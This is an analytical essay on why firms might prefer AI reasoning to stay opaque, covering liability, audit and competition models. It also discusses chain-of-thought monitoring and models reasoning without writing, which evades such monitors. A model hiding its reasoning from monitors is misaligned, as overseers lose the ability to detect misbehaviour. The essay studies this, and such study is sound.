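# When developers and deployers of AI prefer that a model's reasoning stay opaque

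## What opacity means and how a preference for it could be shown

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), opacity means that a given audience cannot see how a system reached its output. A system that scores a loan application or recommends how long an insurer should pay for nursing care may give a clear answer without a usable explanation. Part of the reason is technical, since even the people who build the largest models find them hard to understand. But some organisations may also benefit when nobody can read the reasoning. A vendor keeps its product from being copied, an insurer receives fewer appeals, and an army reveals less about what its targeting software looks for. Opacity tends to harm the people the system makes decisions about and whoever must later hold an organisation to account. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines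 accountability.

A dispute over American health insurance involves both explanations. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone recounts how a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used a tool named nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists found that managers had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and a US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about the tool. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over policies, training materials and documents on its internal AI review board. Cofone thinks the opacity was a choice. Whether an outsider can establish that a company chose opacity depends on the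 kind of opacity involved.

### Why large neural networks are hard to read

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic. Text enters as lists of numbers, and each layer of the network combines those numbers using stored values, called weights, until the last layer yields a probability for every possible next word. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting billions of them, a little at a time, to improve the predictions. The designers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Interpretability means both the effort to find out what a model computes internally and the property of being understandable in this way. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

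Examining what makes each neuron in the network respond mostly fails to close the gap, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer that holds a thousand numbers might store several thousand features as overlapping patterns. To read one feature, a researcher has to separate it from the interference of the others.

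Methods for making a model's internal states readable have improved, but they still give partial accounts. Anthropic, for example, says its Claude models "talk in words but think in numbers", and has trained Claude to translate its internal states into readable text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unresolved whether developers can train networks that are interpretable by default without losing much performance. If they cannot, building an unreadable network does not show that a developer prefers opacity, because there was no readable network with similar performance to choose.

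### What a chain of thought is

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, and the training process rewards it if the final answer is right and adjusts its weights to make the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. In the simplest version, nobody grades the chain of thought.

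*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why models need the chain of thought for long reasoning. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence before it produces a word. The model can return a late result to the early layers only by writing it down and reading it in again. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long sequence of steps has to pass through it. People can usually read it because models learn from human writing.

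People who read a model's written reasoning cannot assume that it is complete. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model must reason in text to succeed from tasks on which it only tends to. Reasoning short enough to fit within the model's layers may never be written down, and harmless-looking text can accompany harmful reasoning. Models are also becoming able to do more reasoning without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on mathematics problems with no written working allowed. According to a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier had only managed problems that would take about six minutes.

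Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning, usually with another model, to detect misbehaviour. When the monitor flags a suspicious passage, the developer can block the action or send it to a person for review. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as the degree to which observers can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that chain-of-thought monitoring is now common, but that many of the properties it depends on are weakening.

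A model's chain of thought can be visible to some readers but not others. With OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, the developer can read all of it, while users get a shortened rewrite called a reasoning summary.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

The most widely used classification of opacity, from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), sorts cases by their source. A company or a state may keep a system's workings secret on purpose. The material may be available, but the people who need it may lack the expertise to read it. Or an expert with full access may still be unable to follow the system, because its mathematics operates at a scale and in a form that human reasoning does not match. The remedy depends on the source. Cofone, who uses much the same division, recommends examining the justification for secrecy, supplying an expert where expertise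 is missing, and, in complex cases, asking for what remains available, such as the training data, error rates and test results.

A firm can choose to make a model complex, so complexity can also be grounds for suspicion, as secrecy is. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, with a three-rule model that a learning algorithm built from public data. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age; otherwise it predicts none. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two make errors at similar rates. Rudin's explanation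 for COMPAS's survival is that a company that charges for predictions has no obvious way to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

COMPAS is an awkward example of chosen complexity because it is opaque more because it is secret than because it is complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it. Better support for Rudin's view comes from the general finding that simple and complex methods often perform about equally on structured data with meaningful features. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions.

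None of this carries over directly to language models, because nobody has a three-rule model that can write software. Developers of language models still choose whether the system reasons in text or in its internal numerical states (latent reasoning), whether to keep the text, and who can read it.

### Hidden from whom, and for what

In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) describes opacity as the inability to survey the steps from an input to an output in good time, and treats it as relative to the person responsible for the decision. He adds that neither users nor engineers can currently follow those steps in real time for large language models. Although they share this limit, audiences differ in what they could do with the reasoning if they had it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone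 and Strandburg (2026) use this difference to argue for disclosing different things to different people.

| Audience | A reason to hide the reasoning from it |
|---|---|
| User | A user could publish an embarrassing passage |
| Person the system decides about | That person would have something specific to appeal against |
| Competitor | A rival could train its own model on the text |
| Regulator | An inspector could find a breach and order changes |
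| Court | A claimant could use the text to prove what the firm knew |
| The deployer itself | Staff who learned of a fault would have to act on it |

The deployer in the last row is the organisation that uses a model on real cases, as distinct from the developer that builds it. Deployers often want to know how their tools work, but information can bring duties, blame or cost, and a deployer may choose not to obtain it for that reason. Economists call this strategic ignorance.

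Four incentives lie behind these reasons:

- An actor limits its legal liability by keeping out of reach the evidence that a claimant or an authority would need to prove fault.
- It denies information to adversaries so that attackers, enemy forces or people gaming the system (changing their behaviour to win a decision they do not merit) cannot learn how to defeat it.
- It protects trade secrets so that competitors cannot copy the product, including by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.
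- It seeks plausible deniability, a position from which it can credibly deny having known of or intended an outcome.

These motives have different effects on safety. A developer worried about copying or about enemy forces can hide a chain of thought from outsiders and still monitor all of it in-house. A developer that wants deniability has a reason not to monitor it at all. Concern about liability could encourage or discourage monitoring, which prevents some of the harms that lead to lawsuits but also creates records that a court may later demand.

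### Telling a preference from a side effect

Opacity can be deliberate, accepted or unavoidable, and the three look alike from outside. It is deliberate when someone who could reduce it chooses to keep or create it because it benefits them. It is accepted when nobody wants it for itself but people tolerate it to get something else, such as lower cost. It is unavoidable when no method available at the time could have prevented it.

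A model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down simply because its developer made it more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when the underlying base model predicts text better, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. The developer may regret the loss of readability, not care, or be relieved that there is less text for a court to request. People rarely write such motives down, especially when they expect a lawsuit. Opacity that a firm once only tolerated can also become deliberate, if a cheap remedy appears and the firm declines it because the opacity has proved useful.

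Since motives are mostly out of view, the evidence has to come from circumstances. Three tests help.

**Was a readable alternative available at tolerable cost?** For simple decision models the cost has a precise form. The algorithm behind Rudin's three rules looks for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy one would give up to have one rule fewer. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Accuracy is only part of the bill, since readable models can take more expert time and harder computation. Rudin thinks that in high-stakes decisions this effort costs less than a flawed model does. A vendor that does not pay for the flaws may do the sum differently, which is why "tolerable" has to mean tolerable once the harm to other people is counted. For a language model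 the alternative is usually a practice, such as keeping the reasoning in text or letting an auditor read it.

**Did the actor know of the alternative?** A firm that had never heard of the alternative may have been careless, but it did not prefer opacity. This test can miss strategic ignorance, where an actor deliberately avoids finding out, so warnings it received and studies it declined to commission also count as evidence. Rudin suggests requiring sellers of black-box models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Such a rule would settle the first two tests together.

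One test of a preference for opacity is whether the actor gained from the opacity itself, since a firm may gain from an opaque product simply because it is the better product. Suppose someone offered the audience in question a complete and accurate account of the model's reasoning, free and with no loss of speed or accuracy. An actor that would turn down the offer prefers opacity, while one that had merely accepted opacity would welcome the offer or be indifferent to it.

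UnitedHealth does fairly badly on the first two tests. Figures on denials and appeals reveal a good deal about how a tool performs without revealing its code. According to the lawsuit, roughly nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, while fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed, and Cofone writes that the company knew both facts. The case is weaker on the third test. An insurer plausibly saves money when patients do not know how often appeals succeed, and Cofone concludes that the company resisted disclosure because it would have revealed what the system was doing. That may well be right, but American defendants routinely resist handing over documents, even harmless ones, so the resistance alone is not enough to support the conclusion.

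Other kinds of evidence also have gaps. An economic model can show under which assumptions a firm would profit from opacity, but not that any real firm reasoned that way. Experiments get closest to motive, because a researcher can remove every other reason for avoiding an explanation and see whether people still avoid it. However, the participants are usually volunteers playing for small sums, not people making decisions for a company. Court and compliance records document real conduct and occasionally include an internal memo, but they cover only disputes that went far enough to leave a record. In military cases, the wish for secrecy is often official policy, but it is hard to find out whether secrecy also hides mistakes from the military's own side. Developers' statements give only the reasons they are willing to share, so a statement that hurts the developer deserves more weight than one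 that flatters it. Measurements of deployed models can establish how much of the reasoning is readable and whether that is changing, but not who wanted it that way.

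## Economic models of liability and audits

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew, intended or could have foreseen. When a person made the decision, lawyers can question that person under oath and read their emails. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that these methods fail when a machine-learning model makes the decision and nobody can say why. If even the model's makers could not predict what it would do, a court can infer little about their intentions from what it did.

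Bathaee, a lawyer trained in computer science, applies this argument to several tests that American courts use. In a market-manipulation case, the claimant may have to show that the trader intended to influence prices, but a trader whose model found its own profitable way to move them may have had no such intent. Other tests depend on the reasons for a decision, which nobody can give if the model is unreadable. Tests of causation have a similar weakness, because a defendant is often liable only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen.

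Bathaee describes a gap in the law without accusing anyone of exploiting it. Still, a firm that could make its model readable has a reason to hesitate, since doing so might supply the missing evidence against it. Bathaee rejects transparency rules because they would burden start-ups and could amount to a ban on models that nobody knows how to make transparent. Bathaee also rejects strict liability, under which whoever causes a harm pays for it however careful they were, on the grounds that people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. The article instead proposes a sliding scale. When a model acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers and users set, and how closely they watched it.

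The argument against strict liability assumes that the firm could not have found out what its model was doing. If it could have, making it pay for the harm gives it a reason to investigate.

### Liability and the decision to find out

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, the economist Steven Shavell (1992) treated ignorance as a choice and asked when the law gives people enough reason to learn how dangerous their activities are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) restate his analysis and its conditions in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. The potential injurer is uninsured and risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average cost. It does not know whether an accident would do a little damage or a lot, but it can find out before deciding how much to spend on care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's own version also assumes that the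 injurer can afford to pay the damages, that nobody else's care affects the risk, and that courts measure the injurer's care without error.

The injurer's expected cost under strict liability is

x + π(x) × d,

where x is spending on care, π(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and d is the damage an accident would do. An informed injurer can choose one level of care for small damage and another for large damage. An uninformed one has to settle on a single level for the average. Being able to adjust can only lower the expected cost, and the injurer bears all of that cost itself, so what it saves by learning equals what society saves. Under these conditions strict liability leads injurers to gather the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care.

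Under negligence, the injurer pays only if its care fell short of a standard, and the result depends on what the injurer is assumed to know. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a model has a fault that will cause $10m of harm, a $3m repair would remove the fault, and looking for it costs nothing. For a firm that has not looked, the expected harm is $2m, which is less than the cost of the repair, so leaving the model alone is reasonable. A firm that has found the fault should repair it, because the expected harm is then $10m.

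| Rule | What the firm must do to avoid paying for harm | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | No amount of care is enough | $2.0m | $0.6m |
| "Complete" negligence | Look, and take the care that the findings call for | $2.0m | $0.6m |
| "Unconditional" negligence | Take the care that an informed firm would take | $2.0m | $0.6m |
| "Conditional" negligence | The same, but only if looking was worth its cost to society | $2.0m | $0.6m |
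| "Actual information" negligence | Take the care that was reasonable given what it knew | $0 | $0.6m |

The firm saves money by staying ignorant only under the last rule. Looking would save society $1.4m but cost the firm $0.6m, so the firm does not look. More generally, a risk-neutral firm prefers ignorance under the "actual information" rule when informed firms spend more on care, on average, than an uninformed firm has to. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this holds whenever the required care rises more and more steeply with the potential damage. If the required care levels off instead, a firm may save money by learning, even under this rule.

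Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite an argument by Kaplow and Shavell that negligence may also lead firms to spend too much on information, because an informed firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm that remains. *Precaution v. avoidance*, a theoretical comparison of negligence and strict liability, finds negligence superior when firms can spend money on escaping responsibility as well as on preventing harm. One plausible reason is that a careful firm has a defence under negligence, whereas under strict liability it still gains by making the harm hard to trace, which it could do by using an unreadable model.

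### A worked example

Proof is the other half of the problem. In the table above, courts always know who caused the harm, whereas someone whom a model has treated unfairly first has to show it. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. All the numbers here are invented:

- The model is discriminatory with probability 0.2, and repairing it costs $3m.
- If it discriminates, a victim proves the case with probability 0.1 when the model is opaque and 0.5 when it is interpretable.
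- The penalty is $2m if the bank did not know and $10m if it did.

Looking is again free, and a repaired model gives rise to no penalties.

| What the bank does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stays opaque | 0.2 × 0.1 × $2m | $0.04m |
| Looks and does not repair | 0.2 × 0.5 × $10m | $1.0m |
| Looks and repairs when needed | 0.2 × $3m | $0.6m |

Staying opaque costs the bank $0.04m and leaves it $0.56m better off than the next-best choice. Raising the penalty for knowing violations would not change this. A $50m penalty would make inspecting the model without repairing it much more expensive, but the bank would not have chosen that anyway.

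If the court instead presumes fault whenever the bank produces no explanation, the chance of proof against an opaque bank rises to 0.9 and the penalty to $10m. Staying opaque then costs 0.2 × 0.9 × $10m = $1.8m. Looking and repairing still costs $0.6m and is now the cheapest choice. It would remain the cheapest even if looking itself cost up to $1.2m.

The presumption works here because it changes two numbers at once. If only the chance of proof rose to 0.9, opacity would cost $0.36m. If only the penalty rose to $10m, it would cost $0.2m. Both are still below $0.6m. In general, when looking is free, a bank that would repair what it found does better to stay opaque as long as

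chance of proof if opaque × penalty if ignorant < cost of repair.

The probability that the model discriminates cancels out because it multiplies both sides. With a penalty of $2m and a repair cost of $3m, the bank would not examine the model's reasoning even if any discrimination were certain to be proved.

Some evidence supports the low chance of proof against an opaque model. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) worked through hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. Even assuming that the defendant hands over documents, training data and logs, they concluded that victims would struggle to prove a fault or defect and its link to the damage, and they recommended easing the burden of proof. However, they concentrated on physical damage and left out purely software-based cases. A rejected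 loan applicant may have a better chance, since comparing approval rates across groups can reveal discrimination without anyone opening the model. If such statistics raised the chance of proof to 0.5 for the opaque model too, opacity would cost $0.2m, and the bank would still prefer it because the penalty for ignorance is so low.

### Audits and investment in explainability

Victims are often badly placed to investigate, so a regulator may do it for them. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model what happens when a firm knows that an audit may come. The players are a firm that wants to maximise profit and a regulator that wants to limit harm without spending too much on audits. By explainability they mean how well people, whether the firm's managers or the regulator, can identify misconduct by the algorithm. In the basic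 version the game runs as follows:

1. The firm chooses an explainability level x, which the regulator does not see. The algorithm has a natural level x₀, and moving away from it in either direction costs money. Going above x₀ counts as investment in explainability and going below it as obfuscation.
2. The firm decides how much effort to put into compliance. The effort sets the probability p that the algorithm does nothing wrong. At the same time the regulator chooses how often to audit, m.
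3. If there is misconduct and an audit finds it, the firm pays a fine F. If neither side catches it before large-scale use, society suffers a loss K.

The firm minimises

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F.

C(x) is the cost of moving explainability away from its natural level. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because a firm that understands its algorithm can find and fix problems more cheaply. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct (1 − p), the chance of an audit (m), the chance that the audit finds the misconduct (η(x)), and the fine (F). The regulator weighs the cost of auditing against the expected harm from undetected misconduct, (1 − p) × (1 − m × η(x)) × K.

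Explainability therefore has two effects on a firm that faces audits. It makes compliance cheaper, but it may also help the auditor. If it does not help the auditor, so that η is constant, audits always lead the firm to invest in explainability. If it does, the firm compares the two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the chance of misconduct is 0.3, the chance of an audit is 0.5 and the fine is $10m. A more explainable algorithm would raise the auditor's success rate from 0.2 to 0.6, and with it the expected fine from $0.3m to $0.9m. Unless the change saves the firm more than $0.6m in other ways, it will not make it. Lambin and Raizonville derive the exact condition. The firm invests if

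(1 − p) × (η′/η) × (Ψₚ / −Ψₓ) < 1,

and obfuscates if the left-hand side is above 1. Here η′/η is the proportional gain in audit success from slightly more explainability, Ψₚ is the cost of slightly more compliance, and −Ψₓ is what slightly more explainability saves on compliance. Obfuscation is most likely when compliance is expensive, when explainability does little to make it cheaper, and when it helps the auditor a great deal.

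In one special case, which resembles the present position of many regulators, an auditor can find nothing in the algorithm at its natural level of explainability. The only equilibrium then has no audits, no compliance effort and no investment in explainability. The technology is already opaque enough that the firm does not need to obfuscate. Lambin and Raizonville recommend considering a minimum explainability standard in this case, though they concede that a regulator would first have to define and measure explainability.

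Where audits cause obfuscation, the paper also considers having no audits at all. Without audits, the firm has no reason to obfuscate, so the algorithm would be more explainable. But this advice is harder to accept because the misconduct would continue. The firm would have no fines to avoid, and its best choice in the model is to make no compliance effort unless misconduct hurts the firm itself.

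Mandatory disclosure changes the order of moves. The firm must reveal its explainability level, though not its code or its explanations, before the regulator decides how often to audit. The regulator may audit a firm with an explainable algorithm less often, reasoning that the firm has low compliance costs and is probably complying. This gives the firm an extra reason to invest in explainability. When explainability does not affect the quality of audits, this is the only effect, and disclosure always raises both explainability and compliance.

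When explainability does help auditors, however, the regulator may prefer to audit explainable firms, because those audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism". Firms that expect it invest less in explainability. Disclosure reduces both explainability and compliance if the fine is small and explainability greatly improves audits but does little to lower the cost of extra compliance. The regulator could avoid the problem by committing not to target explainable firms, but firms would have to believe the commitment. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that legislators write this commitment into the regulator's objectives.

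In the model, firms choose too little explainability even when fines bring compliance up to the right level, because better detection by auditors benefits society but hurts the firm. Lambin and Raizonville also remark, without deriving it, that making firms prove their innocence would greatly strengthen the incentive to invest. This agrees with the presumption of fault in the bank example.

The model assumes a single level of explainability for everyone, which is a serious limitation. A firm can often understand its system without letting an auditor do so, as when a developer reads a chain of thought that it hides from outsiders. This makes compliance cheaper for the firm without improving audits, so the firm has more incentive to understand its system than the model implies and less incentive to disclose what it learns.

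### Developer or deployer

The bank in the example both owned the model and paid for its faults. Often the developer and the deployer are separate companies, and either can be held liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares the two arrangements. In its model, the developer first decides how much to invest in the accuracy of an AI system. An expert, such as a doctor, then chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that may harm the patient, and the system recommends one of them. With some probability the recommendation is a hallucination, a plausible answer without a sound basis that is right only by chance. The doctor can pay to check it, which catches some hallucinations but not all. The doctor knows the system's price and the general state of the technology, but cannot see how much the developer invested.

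If the doctor is liable, the doctor bears the full consequences of a mistake and so checks the recommendation exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in improving accuracy beyond that of existing technology, because buyers cannot see the improvement and will not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, though less than would be ideal. The doctor can then follow a favourable recommendation and leave the developer to pay if the patient is harmed, so a doctor with little reputation at stake never checks.

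Such a doctor also has a reason not to check for hallucinations. A doctor who never checked can pass the liability to the developer, but loses that option if a check exposes a hallucination and a court can later establish that it did. Strong concern for reputation changes the result, and De Chiara and colleagues find cases in which doctors check too much or take too few risks when the developer is liable.

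They conclude that doctors should be liable only where liability is needed to make them check. The case for developer liability grows as the technology becomes accurate enough to use without checking. They also consider a rule under which the doctor pays if he or she did not check, and the developer pays otherwise. This rule often does better than making the doctor liable in every case, but a court has to be able to verify that the check took place, which depends on deployers keeping records.

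Careful checking and investment in accuracy conflict because the buyer cannot see how accurate the system is. De Chiara and colleagues point to earlier work by Hay and Spier, in which making users solely liable gave the best outcome as long as users could afford to pay and could observe what the manufacturer spent on safety. A developer with an unusually accurate system loses money when buyers cannot see its accuracy, and would gain by proving it to them. A voluntary promise to pay can partly substitute for visible quality. De Chiara and colleagues interpret Microsoft's 2023 offer to protect paying customers from copyright claims over AI output this way, since a company that will have to pay has a reason to prevent infringement.

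### What opacity costs the firm

A firm that cannot read its AI model may miss errors, lose customers who want explanations and pay more for insurance. If these losses together exceeded $0.56m, the bank would examine its model's reasoning even without a presumption of fault. The economic models can account for such losses. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, the term C(x) can include customers who value transparency, and the saving on compliance reflects errors that the firm finds itself. How far these costs offset the legal advantage of opacity depends on who bears them.

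Undetected errors matter to a firm only when it pays for them. A bank loses money if its model approves borrowers who default, but much less if the model turns down people who would have repaid. A firm may therefore study its model closely for the errors that lose it money and ignore the rest.

Customers exert pressure only if they can tell a readable product from an unreadable one and care about the difference. The customer for a scoring tool is usually the bank, which may care less about explanations than the applicant does. Lambin and Raizonville cite a 2019 McKinsey survey in which 39% of respondents recognised explainability as a risk but only 21% said they were actively addressing it. This gap is consistent with weak commercial pressure, but the survey predates today's language models, and a company may recognise a risk without thinking it worth spending much on.

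Insurance can weaken or strengthen a firm's reasons to stay ignorant of its product's risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that liability policies usually renew every year and that premiums can rise sharply after losses, which gives an ignorant firm some reason to improve. But they also find that under strict liability, insurance can make ignorance attractive where it otherwise would not be. A firm that has not investigated can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates and finds that its product is dangerous, its costs rise, and a risk-averse firm may prefer not to take that chance. The effect depends on the policy's design. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe one under which firms gain by investigating, because it charges every firm the same premium and gives a rebate to those that investigate and then pay for the extra care a dangerous product needs.

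In these models, whether a firm profits from opacity depends mostly on how the penalty for an ignorant firm compares with the cost of repair, and on how much harder opacity makes it to prove a case. The cost of making a system readable also matters, and Lambin and Raizonville may overstate it for some systems. They assume that the most accurate algorithms tend to be the least explainable, but Rudin found little or no such trade-off for structured data. None of these models uses values measured from real firms. An employee's incentives also differ from the company's, since the person who decides not to investigate may have left by the time anyone sues.

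## Economic models of gaming, copying and competition

Firms usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game a rule they could read or that rivals would copy it. They rarely say that secrecy limits their liability. School officials in New York City cited both gaming and copying as reasons for not telling parents how the city's admissions lottery algorithm works. Such fears can be genuine, but Cofone and Strandburg point out that an organisation hiding careless or biased work would give the same reasons.

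Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot see how well it does the job. The public is the principal, and the agents are the organisations that build or use decision systems. That is uncontroversial for government agencies, to which the law delegates power. Cofone and Strandburg extend it to private employers, lenders and landlords because laws on discrimination and consumer protection require these firms to serve public purposes when they make decisions, and outsiders see the decisions but not the effort and compromises behind them. The argument requires only that a bank, for example, does not bear all the consequences of its mistakes and that the public cannot see them, so it does not depend on calling the bank an agent of the public, a label some readers will resist.

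The predictive policing tool PredPol shows how the two sides' interests can diverge. Between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this happens because a police department objects when the software misses a crime but not when it raises a false alarm, and the people it wrongly flags have no say.

### Testing the two defences

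A job applicant who learns how a screening tool works might invent work experience, delete a detail that the tool wrongly counts against her, or take a course in software the job requires. Only inventing experience is gaming, because the other two responses lead to better decisions. According to Cofone and Strandburg, publishing a detail of a tool creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions. The tool must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what it is supposed to measure, people must be able to change that stand-in, the change must be worth making, and it must leave them no more deserving. A charity that looks for committed staff by asking for ten hours of volunteering meets all four conditions. If it asks for five years at ten hours a week, few people without commitment will bother, so it can publish the rule safely.

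The copying defence serves a public purpose, since trade secrecy lets a firm recover what it spent on an invention before rivals can imitate it. The law normally limits this protection by allowing rivals to take a product apart or invent the same thing themselves. Neither limit works well for decision tools, because the firm uses the tool in private, the results are scattered among the people it decides about, and often nobody else has the data needed to build another. Yet the firm may have collected that data cheaply through its ordinary business, in which case the long protection does not reward a large investment. The defence is weaker still when a government commissioned the tool and paid for its development. It is strongest for an accurate commercial tool that cost a lot to build.

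There is little evidence of actual copying. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, wrote that they knew of no research showing that explanations had led to copycats in practice. Language models may be different, because a rival can use their written reasoning for distillation.

### Error profiles

To judge such claims, a regulator needs evidence that a firm can publish without helping anyone game or copy its tool. Cofone and Strandburg propose the error profile, which records how often a tool makes each kind of mistake for each group of people. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person concerned, and false if it is wrong from society's point of view. Refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it is a false negative, and lending to someone who defaults is a false positive. Knowing that a bank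 wrongly refuses 30% of reliable borrowers does not help an unreliable borrower get a loan or a competitor build the same tool.

Suppose a bank's tool assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay but refused (false negatives) | 50 (10%) | 150 (30%) |
| Would default | 500 | 500 |
| Would default but approved (false positives) | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) |
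| All mistakes | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

A bank that published only totals could report an error rate of 20% for each group and, across both groups, 20% for each kind of mistake. Breaking the errors down by both group and kind of mistake would show that the tool is lenient with group A and harsh on group B. COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, had a similar pattern. Its overall error rates for Black and white defendants were close, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

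Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, such a pattern creates a presumption that the bank must disclose more about the tool, to the public or to an oversight body, unless it can satisfactorily justify the difference. There can be good reasons for a difference. Criminal courts, for example, deliberately let some guilty people go free in order to convict fewer innocent ones, and a bank may have less data on one group than on the other. A firm that cannot produce an error profile fails the minimum standard.

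The profile also helps in judging the excuses. A tool that makes few mistakes of either kind is usually hard to game, because what it measures is closely tied to merit. It is also the most likely to contain something worth copying, whereas a tool that makes many mistakes of both kinds has little to protect. Tools of middling quality are harder to judge, but the firm's own conduct is a clue. If a bank already lends to 150 unreliable applicants in group A, its claim that it must prevent undeserved approvals is not very convincing.

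However, Cofone and Strandburg go too far when they see no general reason to expect more gaming than correction of mistakes with middling tools that treat groups alike and make both kinds of mistake equally often. A tool with the same totals as the bank's, but no difference between the groups, would refuse 1,000 people, of whom 200 would have repaid and 800 would not. If publishing the rule let one in ten of each turn a refusal into an approval, 20 people would correct a mistake and 80 would get loans they cannot repay. The two numbers would be equal only if reliable borrowers were four times as likely as the others to succeed. A tool's error profile is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not show how many people would game a published rule.

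### How a secret rule can lose accuracy

The effect of publishing a rule depends heavily on what people do when they cannot see it. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure this effect by dividing the designer's cost when the rule is public and people respond to it strategically by the cost when the rule is hidden. They assume that people respond strategically only to a rule they can see.

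*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from the observation that people guess at hidden rules. Loan applicants compare notes with friends, and volunteers in Germany pooled their data to work out the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The paper studies a bank that expects applicants to pad their applications and raises its pass mark to compensate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reliable borrowers have a natural score of at least 600, and that anyone will add up to 50 points if that gets them the loan. The bank sets the pass mark at 650. If it publishes the mark, everyone with a natural score of 600 or more reaches it and everyone below 600 falls short, so the rule sorts people perfectly despite the padding.

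Now suppose the bank hides the pass mark and applicants believe it is 640, 10 points too low. Those between 600 and 640 raise their scores only to 640 and those between 640 and 650 do nothing, so the error shuts out everyone between 600 and 650. Guessing 10 points too high does less damage. If applicants believe the mark is 660, only those between 600 and 610 give up, because they think they cannot reach it.

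Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published.

They prove that the price is positive whenever secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can improve accuracy only by correcting the published rule's errors, so the share of people whose outcomes it corrects cannot exceed that error rate. If the published rule errs on 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%, secrecy corrects the outcome for at most 5% and makes it wrong for at least 7%.

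In simulations based on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, applicants could alter six features, such as available credit and use of bank cards, and each inferred the lender's rule from a sample of earlier decisions. Keeping the rule secret reduced the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points when the samples were small, and by about four even when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. With small samples, roughly half of the applicants with good risk grades were refused loans that they would have received under a published rule. Poorly connected applicants were especially at risk. One would have been approved on her true details, but the platform had refused all but one of her contacts, and the lender rejected her after she changed her application to fit the rule she had inferred.

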